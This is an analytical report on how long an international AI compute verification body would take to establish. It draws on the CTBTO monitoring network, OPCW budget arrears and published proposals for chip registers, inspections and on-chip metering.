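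*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November, largely because of unpaid American dues. In the Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Greg Koblentz, an outside expert, said that the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October. If that is right, it still owed about €13.6 million, or roughly two-thirds of the shortfall.

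The OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve, and its head told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The pause affected important and expensive work in Syria, where inspectors had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons after the fall of the Assad government.

The Commission was in less immediate danger. Its collection rate improved slightly between December 2025 and May 2026, but in June the EU (2026) urged all signatories to pay their arrears and asked the secretariat to keep sharing its contingency plans.

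US arrears extend well beyond verification. *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (Amiri and Lee, 2026) reports that the United States paid the United Nations nothing in 2025 and was about $5 billion behind in August 2026. Being useful to the United States does not reliably protect an agency's funding either. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) notes that the State Department had identified the two agencies as directly advancing US national security.

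These crises are linked because the same governments pay much of the bill for each organisation. An AI monitoring body that used the same scale of dues would depend on them too, and a dispute over the United Nations could leave it short of money even if nobody objected to its work. A new body would be especially exposed because it would have no reserve, and even the OPCW's reserve, about a tenth of its annual budget, did not cover the gap. An AI body that received its first two or three years of funding in advance could keep recruiting staff and building its systems through a similar dispute, so anyone forecasting its start date should check whether its founders have arranged that.

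### Affordability and willingness to pay

The nuclear-test monitoring network costs very little compared with spending on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips. At $365 billion, a conservative figure, they would spend $1 billion a day. The Commission's 2025 budget equals less than four hours of that spending, and its budgets for 29 years add up to just over three days of it.

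An AI monitoring body might cost more than the Commission, because it would need highly paid specialists and might have to inspect sites that change constantly. The world could afford one even at ten times the Commission's budget, which would be less than 0.5% of what these four companies spend.

We can't infer much from that about whether anyone would pay for it. The companies invest because they expect a return, whereas monitoring would benefit everyone and inconvenience the companies. Governments would normally pay the dues, but in 2025 and 2026 some left even small bills unpaid. The OPCW's entire shortfall was about €21 million, a trivial sum for the United States, so expense cannot have been the reason for not paying.

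A levy on AI companies or chip sales would avoid some of this. At 0.1% of $365 billion, it would raise $365 million a year, more than two and a half times the Commission's 2025 budget. But national governments would have to legislate for the levy and collect it, so a government that wanted to withhold its dues could withhold the levy too. The body would also depend on income from the companies it inspects, and states with little AI industry might doubt its independence. Collecting the levy in many countries would reduce both risks, but most of the spending is in a few.

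## Why the last stations took so long, and which causes would recur for AI

A shortage of money explains only a small part of the delay, and late payment by the largest contributors explains a little more. Most of the facilities the Commission has not yet installed are planned for places where politics or war is the most likely obstacle. An AI monitoring body would avoid some of the Commission's difficulties, especially building at remote sites, but it would probably have more trouble getting consent from the states that matter most.

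Frantz, Khan and Prasad, in a collection of fellowship papers from CTBTO (2026), list 19 stations and two laboratories that were still only planned in 2024. The list gives countries but no reasons, so the last column below is inferred from each country's situation and the locations named in the treaty.

| Where the facility belongs | Number | Likeliest obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No host state assigned | 4 | No government has taken on the station |
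| Egypt, Iran, Pakistan | 6 | None has ratified the treaty, and Pakistan has not signed it |
| Central African Republic, Ethiopia, Libya | 4 | Civil war since 2010 |
| Antarctica (one British, one American), Marion Island (South Africa), Everest (Nepal) | 4 | Remoteness |
| Brazil (2), China (1) | 3 | Unclear; two of the three are laboratories |

By this classification, politics or war is the most likely obstacle for 14 of the 21 facilities, and remoteness for four. The eight stations that were installed but not certified at the end of 2025 are a separate problem.

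### Remote sites and heavy engineering

The hydroacoustic stations need the most engineering. Six of the 11 use underwater microphones at depths of 600 to 1,200 metres, connected to the shore by cables tens of kilometres long, according to *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Aust, Asada and colleagues, 2008). The other five use seismic sensors on the coast, which are less sensitive but much cheaper. Underwater equipment is also hard to keep running. Engineers laid the cable for the station off Chile's Juan Fernández Islands in 2003 and had to repair the station in 2014, as photographs in EARTH show.

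Even so, the hydroacoustic network is the only one of the four that the Commission has finished. Distance did not delay construction much on Easter Island either, though it is one of the most isolated inhabited places in the world. Chile's nuclear energy commission and the secretariat built an infrasound station there between January and November 2004, according to CTBTO's *Featured Stations*. When the host government wants a station, difficult terrain seems to add months or a few years. The four sites in the table are more extreme, and stations there may take much longer.

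### Consent from 89 governments

The host state owns and operates each station under rules that the Commission sets. The two sides can settle the details in a facility agreement, in which the host promises to test, run and maintain the station and send its data to Vienna. The host also gives the Commission's staff access and legal immunities, and exempts equipment from taxes and customs duties. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* leaves the terms to agreements or arrangements "as appropriate in each case", so the Commission has to negotiate with each of the 89 host states.

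By the end of 2025, 50 host states had signed facility agreements, and 42 of the agreements were in force. Côte d'Ivoire became the 51st signatory in March 2026. CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* shows that sixteen agreements, including those with Canada and Kenya, took effect on the day of signature, while the United Kingdom's took more than four years to enter into force and Israel's more than nine. Sri Lanka signed in 2000, and its agreement is still not in force.

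Most of the network did not have to wait for facility agreements. The United States, China, Japan and Germany have never signed one, although the United States hosts more facilities than any other country. Chile signed in 2014, ten years after the Easter Island station was built. The Commission exchanged letters with governments as an interim arrangement. By November 2002 it had concluded only 22 full agreements, according to CTBTO's *Facility Agreement concluded with Czech Republic* (2008), but letters and agreements together covered 309 of the 337 facilities, in 76 of the 89 host states. The Commission had certified fewer than 50 facilities by then, so most of the network had legal permission well before it was completed.

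The agreements are a better guide to the last few facilities. The 42 states with an agreement in force host roughly 185 facilities, about 55% of the network, and four of those were still only planned in 2024. The other host states have about 150, of which 13 were only planned. A facility was about four times as likely to be missing (9% against 2%) if its host had no agreement in force. That doesn't prove that the lack of an agreement caused the delay, because a government that does not want a station has no reason to sign. An agreement doesn't guarantee installation either, since the Central African Republic's has been in force since 2010 and neither of its two stations is installed.

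The process can take a long time even with a cooperative host such as Ecuador. Ecuador signed in February 2015, and its two stations were still at the planning stage in March 2016, according to Global Issues' *CTBTO to Install Two Nuclear Monitoring Stations in Ecuador* (2016). Neither station was among the facilities still planned in 2024, and in 2025 the secretariat sent a maintenance team to one of the two.

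Frantz and colleagues, relying partly on an unnamed CTBTO official, give several reasons why governments hesitate. Some fear that the sensors could reveal military movements or that other states could use the data for intelligence. Others have doubts about the treaty, lack trained staff or do not want to pay for maintenance. The United States has been reluctant to sign an agreement before the treaty enters into force.

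Routine administration also causes delays. Aust and colleagues mention ministries that take a long time to assign a radio frequency to a station. Customs clearance is still a concern for the Commission, which sent 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025. But political decisions can restart progress on stations that have been stalled for years. In August 2025 CTBTO credited political agreements and outreach for progress in several states where there had been little or none.

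### A fixed list of stations

The treaty names the state responsible for each station, except for the four without a host. Because the Commission cannot yet change the network's design, it probably cannot drop a station in an unwilling country or build one in a willing neighbour instead. With a more flexible list of stations, it might have finished the network years ago, though with weaker coverage in some regions.

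At least eight facilities must have returned to the planning stage after September 2017. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System* (2017), a map of the network, shows 17 facilities planned and 16 under construction that month. Eighteen months later, CTBTO's *International Monitoring System* (2019) shows 25 planned and six under construction, although the number certified had risen from 289 to 297. The maps give no reason for the change. Projects may have stalled, or the Commission may have changed how it classified them.

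Pakistan and Saudi Arabia are the only states on the list that have not signed the treaty. A non-signatory must separately grant the Commission legal status, tax exemptions and staff protections under national law. Pakistan's two stations were still only planned in 2024, but Saudi Arabia had no facilities still at the planning stage, so working with a government outside the treaty seems possible.

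Frantz and colleagues suggest offering free site surveys to India and other possible hosts for the four unassigned stations, without asking them to sign the treaty first.

### Certification standards

An infrasound station in Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean, was installed in 2009 and was still awaiting certification in early 2020, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. France has ratified the treaty, and its facility agreement has been in force since 2004, so politics probably doesn't explain the delay. The station has probably been certified since then, because at the end of 2025 CTBTO counted no infrasound stations as installed but uncertified.

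Seven of the eight stations in that category were auxiliary seismic stations, and the eighth was a primary seismic station. Auxiliary stations may be so common among those waiting because their host states must pay for upkeep.

### No deadline

The verification system has to be ready only when the treaty enters into force, so the Commission has no deadline. The host states are under little legal pressure either. Giovannini notes that even sending data to Vienna is voluntary for now.

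Experts underestimated how slow the last stage would be. In 2008, with 80% of the stations installed and 68% certified, Aust and colleagues wrote that the system was expected to be 90% complete "in another few years". On the 2017 map, 304 facilities, just over 90%, were installed or certified. The certified total did not reach 90% until 2021.

It would be easy to blame the nine states whose missing ratifications keep the treaty from entering into force. However, figures in Frantz and colleagues show that they host 94 facilities between them, of which the Commission has certified 84. That is 89%, close to the 91% for the whole network. The differences among the nine are much larger:

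| States without ratification | Facilities | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, United States | 82 | 80 |
| Egypt, Iran, Israel, Pakistan | 12 | 4 |
| India, North Korea | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four certified facilities in the second row are in Israel. So the great powers have hosted nearly everything the treaty assigned to them without being bound by it, while the gaps are concentrated in a few countries with serious regional conflicts. Non-ratification has done more harm to the other parts of the treaty, because states cannot request on-site inspections or formally question each other about suspicious events under the treaty. Giovannini describes proposals to put the treaty, or some of its verification measures, into effect without all 44 ratifications. Russia and the members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, rejected these proposals because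 they would not bind nuclear-armed states that stayed out.

### Which causes would an AI monitoring body face?

| Cause | Would an AI monitoring body face it? |
|---|---|
| Remote sites and heavy engineering | Hardly. Large data centres need power, fast networks and staff, so most are easy to reach. The body would need no sensors in the ocean or Antarctica, though it might have trouble finding a site that its owner wanted to hide. |
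| A fixed list | Only if the founders wrote one into the treaty. They could set a compute threshold instead and let the body update the list of sites. |
| Certification | Yes, in a different form. Members would need to trust the chip counts and computing logs before using them to accuse anyone. |
| No deadline | Only if the founders tied the start of work to ratification by a long list of states. |
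| Host-state consent | Yes. Fewer governments would have to agree, but each would have to reveal more. |
| States that refuse | Yes, and each refusal would leave a larger gap. |

Consent and refusal are the most important of these causes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that checking what happens inside data centres would expose valuable secrets, though it grants that their size and visible power supplies make them much easier to locate than underground test sites. Daley considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a compute threshold. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Even summary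 records, collected over time, might reveal how often a company runs experiments.

Daley expects a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which raises doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the rival country then use this doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid. He bases this on the history of arms control, since no AI agreement exists to test it on. It is plausible because some governments hesitate even over seismic stations, which reveal far less than computing logs.

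Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. There were other disagreements too, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed intrusive checks. The 1996 treaty does allow on-site inspections, in which up to 40 inspectors at a time can search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and it lets the host protect sensitive information unrelated to the search.

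Test monitoring has a much better record with sensors than with inspections. China, Russia and the United States accepted 80 stations and laboratories that monitor mostly for events elsewhere, but no state has yet had to admit a treaty inspection team to look for evidence of a secret test. An AI monitoring body could count buildings and chips without much access, but checking a training run would be closer to an on-site inspection. The Commission's rapid progress from 2003 to 2008 is a poor guide to that part of the work.

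An AI monitoring body would need the consent of far fewer countries than the Commission did, but each refusal would matter more, because neighbouring countries can detect a large nuclear test but not a training run. If a country refused AI inspectors, all its data centres would be outside the system, and other states would know only what they could learn from satellites, chip sales and intelligence.

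In 2002, about five and a half years after the secretariat started work, 76 of the 89 host states (85%) had accepted some legal arrangement. As a rough illustration, if two states were essential to an AI body and each independently had an 85% chance of agreeing in that time, the chance that both would agree would be 73%. With five essential states, it would be 45%. These figures are probably too high, because the Commission was asking for much less than access to a data centre.

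### Does a political delay count?

There is a good argument for leaving the last stations out of a timeline estimate. Two-thirds of the missing facilities in the 2024 list probably face political trouble or war. Easter Island's station took eleven months to build, and the Commission certified about 32 facilities a year when hosts were willing and sites were ready. A group of states that already agreed on AI monitoring would not need to persuade Pakistan or wait for peace in Libya. On this view, the decades of waiting were due to the reluctance of a few governments and are not evidence of how fast engineers and inspectors can work.

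This is largely right about the missing stations but overstated for the work as a whole. Guadeloupe's station waited more than a decade in a supportive country. The four remote sites and the three unexplained cases make up a third of the list, and certification ran years behind installation even when construction went well. Even willing states should expect several years of ordinary delay. In its best years, the Commission also relied on mature instruments and inherited stations, which an AI monitoring body would lack.

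The opposing argument is that politics still matters, because the political obstacles would be worse for an AI monitoring body. The IMS could work without Pakistan, but an AI body without the United States or China would miss much of the world's most advanced computing. Both countries have military and commercial reasons to keep that computing secret. Technical progress might not help either, since Daley points out that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists.

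The history of the test ban supports him on this point. Many supporters hoped that a working network would persuade the remaining states to ratify. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the Commission's secretariat, said in 2016 that there was "no better way" to convince them. The certified share of the stations has risen from 68% in 2008 to 91% now, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, the same number as in 2008. Indonesia has ratified since then, but Russia has withdrawn its ratification. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, according to The Korea Times, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which they deny.

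Monitoring may still have helped to win over governments that were already sympathetic. Ratifications rose from 144 in 2008 to 179 in 2026, though the network was only one of several possible reasons. Hosts also got useful data in return. The Commission supplies data for tsunami warnings to nine countries, and Japanese authorities said it helped them issue timely alerts after the 2011 earthquake. Giovannini says the United States and other countries came to value the network because it gave them data that their own systems could not match.

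An AI monitoring body would have less to offer in this way. Its main benefit to a great power would be early warning of what its rival was doing. Daley thinks this could be enough if neither side expects a temporary lead in AI to become permanent, because both would then gain from avoiding surprises. A government that believed its lead could become decisive would have little reason to share information with the country it was trying to beat. Whether the United States and China agree to monitoring may therefore depend more on how much they think a lead is worth than on how good the monitoring is. The IMS's construction record can help estimate how long the work would take after they agree, but not when they would agree.

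## What an AI monitoring body must build, and how long each part may take

An AI monitoring body could probably register the world's large data centres and inspect a first group of them within one to two and a half years of an agreement. Checking what the chips in those data centres compute would take longer, between two and eight years, because it depends on hardware that nobody has finished designing. Both ranges come from rough estimates by a few researchers, who assume governments treat the work as urgent.

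### How many sites the body would watch

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job into three tasks: finding the AI chips that already exist, tracking new ones from the factory, and making sure nobody uses the known ones for forbidden purposes. They cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings for only 15%. It relied on public sources and looked only for large facilities, so a body that could require owners to list their sites should do much better. Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

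The number of sites depends on the minimum size monitored. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts (MW), including many that do no AI work. Ten megawatts can run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so 20.2 million chips with similar power needs could fill at most about 2,000 sites of that size. With a threshold of 1 MW, the body would have to cover thousands or even tens of thousands of data centres, compared with 337 facilities in the nuclear-test network.

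A high threshold would make it easier to start, but it might not last, because algorithms keep improving and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect the body would have to monitor much smaller sites over time.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that follows. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If the body tracked every new chip from these factories, it would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement started.

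That search gets harder every month that nobody tracks sales. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated the world's stock of high-performance AI chips at the low millions. Epoch's newer count is several times higher, though the definitions may differ. Factory tracking should therefore be among the first parts to start.

### Where the time estimates come from

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the most detailed estimates of how long it would take to design and deploy each of dozens of mechanisms. They assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also assume that thousands of people would be available, so most of the estimated time is for technical research. They call these assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the numbers.

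Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, or speculative. "Near-term" mechanisms still need engineering work but no new science. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

| Part | Scher and Thiergart's estimate | Ansari's rating |
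|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and data centres | under 1 year | near-term |
| Detailed records of training runs | under 1 year | not rated separately |
| Satellite images | under 1 year | not rated separately |
| Counting chips on site | under 1 year | deployable now |
| Joint control of gates and perimeters | under 2 years | not rated separately |
| Network limits outside the chips | 1–2 years | near-term |
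| Sensors beside chips | 1–3 years | not rated separately |
| Locating chips by signal timing | 2–4 years | near-term in software; research needed for strong security |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | 2–5 years | research needed |
| Re-running declared training work | 1–5 years | research needed |
| Data centre that all sides trust | 1–6 years | not rated separately |

The two works agree on the general order. They differ most over locating chips, because one assumes a more determined cheat than the other.

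### Parts that need little new technology

Owners would report to a register how many AI chips they have and where, and would update their entries whenever they sold or moved any. A central office would check the reports against the manufacturers' sales records. Scher and Thiergart allow less than a year for this because it is mostly bookkeeping. They allow one to three years for chip identities that would hold up against forgery by a state, because ordinary serial numbers are easy to fake.

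**Declarations of training runs.** An operator could give a short summary of each run, including its purpose and size. It could also keep a full transcript, with the data, settings and copies of the model saved at intervals, so that someone else could repeat any part of the run. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this record-keeping would take less than a year to arrange. Because the records are sensitive, the operator would probably keep them encrypted until they could be opened in a data centre that both sides trusted.

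Short declarations are still useful because inspectors can add them up. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm how the operator used 6.5 million of them, 700,000 remain unexplained. At the H100's rated speed of about 10^15 FLOPS, those hours could supply about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the commonly proposed 10^25 threshold. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting and think it could be ready within a year. The sums will not be exact, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10^25.

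**Satellite and power checks.** Data centres have distinctive cooling equipment and give off heat day and night. Satellites that can see both already exist, so this part could start almost at once. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. The images also can't show whether a building contains AI chips or other computers. Once inspectors know which chips a site has, they can check its expected power draw against electricity records. This works less well where a site mixes old and new chips.

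The checks will become somewhat less effective over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. At that rate, a cluster matching the computing capacity of one that draws 10 MW today would need only about 2.4 MW in three years, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

**On-site inspection.** Inspectors would check that the declared chips are present, then install cameras and control the gates so that nobody could move chips unnoticed. Ansari considers inspection the only verification method that is deployable now, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include it. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 5% of a site's declared chips were missing, checking 60 at random would uncover at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. If only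 1% were missing, they would need to check about 300 for the same odds. Sampling cannot reveal chips that the operator never declared, so inspectors would also have to search the building.

Inspection takes a lot of staff. Suppose the body visited 500 sites twice a year, and a team of five could complete 20 visits a year, including travel and reports. It would need 50 teams, or 250 inspectors, compared with 325 fixed-term staff in the Commission's entire secretariat. With a threshold of 1 MW, the same schedule would take thousands of inspectors, so the body would have to visit most sites rarely or rely on remote devices.

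**Information from people.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The others rely on security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those who ordered it.

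**Staff and legal immunities.** Inspectors need visas, the right to bring in equipment, and legal protection from arrest and from seizure of their notes. Host governments and companies will want binding rules on what inspectors may record and whom they may tell. Scher and Thiergart's estimates assume that politics causes little delay, so the time for this work must be added to them.

An AI monitoring body could start under interim letters, as the Commission did with most of its host states. Those letters would have to cover more than the Commission's, because a company would be unlikely to open a data centre to inspectors without a clear promise of confidentiality. Recruitment may also be slow, because many people who understand large AI clusters work for the companies under inspection, and a company might object to an inspector who recently worked for another.

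### Parts that need new hardware

**Chip location checks.** A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

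Yet Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years. The servers are cheap and quick to set up, but the method fails if someone extracts the secret key, and nobody knows how well existing chips protect their keys from a state that possesses the chips. Software checks could start much sooner for companies that mostly obey the rules.

**Devices beside the chips.** Simple sensors could measure each machine's power use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and answering users' questions. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could watch an approved task with access to its code, record its signals, and later look only for departures from them. They think this could be ready in under two years.

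Inspectors could also limit the connections between machines. Chips would work in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links would be enough for answering text questions but far too slow for training a large model by current methods. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years, and inspectors could check the limits by looking at the cables and cameras without seeing any code. The limits would block some harmless uses, such as generating video. Ansari is more sceptical, because training methods that need little communication are improving quickly.

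The most ambitious of these devices is a small secure processor sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. It could record what the chip does or stop the chip from running without a licence. Scher and Thiergart expect a version for existing chips to take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and fit. That is less time than a new AI chip would take, because the added processor can be simple and slow.

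Other researchers are trying to do without a processor that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, describes a way to fingerprint all data that enters or leaves a cluster, as raw evidence of what the cluster computed. The method covers only clusters that the monitoring body already knows about.

**Devices on the chips.** Security features inside the chip could give the clearest view. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the calculations it performs, and it can prove to an outsider which software it is running. But Ansari points out that the counters were meant for finding faults, and that the proofs do not yet cover work spread over many chips, whereas frontier training uses thousands. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop proper metering,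 and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that.

These times depend heavily on how secure the hardware has to be. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that spends billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Ansari argues that the hardware only has to show signs of any attack, much as the IAEA relies on evidence of tampering, because even a rich state could not secretly alter thousands of chips one at a time. A flaw inserted in the factory would be worse, since it would affect every chip made there. If negotiators accepted Ansari's standard, engineers could probably finish years earlier than if they had to make chips that nobody could open.

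**A secure data centre with analysts.** An ordinary office with good security could hold the register, satellite images and inspection reports. It is harder to build a place where analysts can repeat part of a declared training run and compare the result with the operator's records. They would need only a small fraction of the original compute, but both sides would have to believe that nothing could leak and that no supplier had hidden a flaw in the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to six years. The low end assumes simpler precautions, such as analysts who live on site and have little contact with the outside.

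The lower part of the one-to-six-year range is unlikely. Even the Commission, which had no company secrets to protect, needed almost three years to take over the work of the Arlington data centre.

### What can happen at the same time

Most of the early work can run in parallel. While lawyers negotiate access, other staff can design the declaration forms, buy satellite images, recruit inspectors and collect sales records from chip manufacturers. Engineers can start on sensors and the secure data centre before the register is complete. More money and people would speed up this work.

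Chip redesign is much harder to speed up. Engineers have to finish a design before a factory can make it, and they can test it properly only on real chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take at least two years, including the testing needed to convince each side that the other had not hidden anything in the chip.

Adversarial testing, in which hired attackers try to defeat the device, can start on early prototypes. But if the attackers find a serious flaw, the engineers have to revise the design, and if production has already begun, they have to repeat most of the previous work. An estimate that includes only one round of testing is probably too short.

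Turnover also takes time, because a new chip design doesn't change the chips companies have already installed. How long it takes depends on how fast total compute grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. At that rate, three-quarters of the world's compute would be in chips less than a year old, and 94% in chips less than two years old. If compute doubled only once a year, reaching 94% would take four years, which matches the deployment period Ansari cites.

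These percentages understate the problem in one respect, because old chips keep working when new ones arrive. Even if the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count were only 6% of the total, they could still train large models. Until their owners scrap them, the body would have to inspect them or fit them with devices.

### The longest path to each system

The shortest possible schedule depends on the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. For a minimal system, the chain has three steps:

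1. The founders agree on interim legal terms and open a secretariat, in about four months if they match the Commission.
2. Governments and companies declare their chips and sites, which takes up to a year.
3. Inspectors visit a sample of the declared sites, which takes up to another year.

If the steps are done strictly in order, they take up to 28 months. But if inspectors start with the largest sites before the last declaration arrives, the body could publish its first findings after about a year. Satellite checks, recruitment and whistleblower programmes run at the same time and shouldn't add to the total. The first step is the most likely to cause delay, because Scher and Thiergart's estimates leave out the negotiations, and four months is fast for an agreement that lets foreign inspectors into private data centres.

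A robust system needs everything in the minimal one, plus the hardware and the secure data centre. It could follow either of two routes.

| | Fitting devices to existing chips | Waiting for new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | 1–2 years | 1.5–4 years |
| Manufacture and installation, or turnover | about 1 year | about 4 years |
| Hardware total | 2–3 years | 5.5–8 years |
| Secure data centre, built in parallel | 1–6 years | 1–6 years |
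| Longest path | 2–6 years | 5.5–8 years |

The first route looks much faster, but one year for installation is now optimistic. If one device could serve a server with eight chips, the 20.2 million chips would need about 2.5 million devices, and installers would have to fit almost 7,000 a day to finish in a year. They could start with the largest sites and leave the smallest to inspectors. The secure data centre would then probably be the last part to finish.

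The low ends of these ranges are also less likely than they look, because a system is ready only when its last part is. If three parts built in parallel each had an even chance of being ready within three years, and their delays were unrelated, the chance of all three being ready by then would be one in eight. For a body with strong political support, four to six years is therefore a more reasonable estimate for the first route than two to three.

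Gan describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause frontier development in 2035. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and training happens only in audited clusters. The scenario ties the pause to the abilities of AI systems, but the six years between the agreement and the pause would be about long enough for the first route.

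Governments could get strong assurance sooner if they allowed much more intrusive checks. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors who could read the developers' code would be ready within one to two years. In an emergency, operators could switch off their AI chips while inspectors watched, which needs almost no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort when other checks leave doubt. Switching off the chips would shut down services that people and companies depend on, so few governments would accept it except for a short time or in a severe crisis.

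### Research spending and when the clock starts

Published totals for spending on AI verification research are hard to find, so it is uncertain whether spending rose in 2026. It has probably been small, judging by the state of the technology. Baker and colleagues named funding as an open problem in 2025 and suggested that government AI institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA could provide it. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had yet built the leading designs for on-chip metering or tested them against physical attack, and urged governments to fund the research before passing laws that depend on it. Researchers published several new proposals in 2026, but these are weak evidence that spending rose, because papers cost much less than prototypes.

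Developing the monitoring mechanisms would probably cost a modest amount. Many of the medium-difficulty mechanisms in Scher and Thiergart's list, including the secure processor, need an innovation that fewer than 200 experts could produce in a year. At $500,000 per expert, a generous figure that includes equipment, each would cost at most $100 million, less than the Commission's budget for 2025. Ansari names four mechanisms as priorities: on-chip metering, proofs of how a model was trained, secure processors and licences built into the hardware. At $100 million each, all four would cost $400 million, a tiny fraction of what the technology companies spend. Mass production would cost much more, but it would begin only after the designers knew whether their devices worked.

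Money matters mainly because it lets the slow work begin. Governments could fund research on AI hardware before they reach an agreement, just as the GSETT trials began before the nuclear-test treaty. If a serious programme to build new chips started at the beginning of 2027, the chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035, based on published estimates.

Ansari warns of another risk in waiting, since governments can impose a design on the world's chips only while a few companies make them. Ansari estimates that this could stop being true as early as 2032 or as late as 2036. A forecast for a robust system should therefore count from the year someone starts paying for the hardware, which could be well before an agreement or several years after it.

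## How quickly other inspection bodies began work

The nuclear-test network has several peculiarities, such as a treaty that never entered into force, a fixed list of stations and a twenty-year scientific head start. One case can't show which of these set the pace, or how much the pace of such projects normally varies. Five other inspection regimes help answer both questions. Their first inspections came between six weeks and about six years after the agreements that created them, and the delay depended mostly on how much the founders had settled or prepared beforehand.

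Five cases are still a small sample, and they are less independent than they look. The IAEA ran its own inspections, the nuclear inspections in Iraq and the checks under the Iran deal. It was also the model for the OPCW, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

### Dates and intervals

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, a task it calls safeguards. The OPCW does a similar job under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each side inspected the other. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered inspections to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. The 2015 Iran deal limited Iran's nuclear programme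 in exchange for sanctions relief.

| Regime | Agreement | Entry into force | First inspection | Broad coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1962 | 1978 |
| OPCW | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 | mid-2001 |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | August 1988 |
| UN inspectors in Iraq | April 1991 | April 1991 | May 1991 | late 1994 |
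| Iran deal | July 2015 | January 2016 | January 2016 (extra checks) | January 2016 |

"Broad coverage" means something different in each row. For the INF Treaty, it is the date by which inspectors had visited every listed site. For the OPCW, it is the 1,000th inspection, when its inspectors had worked at 462 facilities in 49 countries, according to OPCW (2001). For the IAEA, it is the year its inspectors gained access to most of Western Europe. For Iraq, it is the start of long-term monitoring with cameras and sensors. The Iran deal had broad coverage from its first day because the IAEA was already inspecting Iran's declared nuclear sites.

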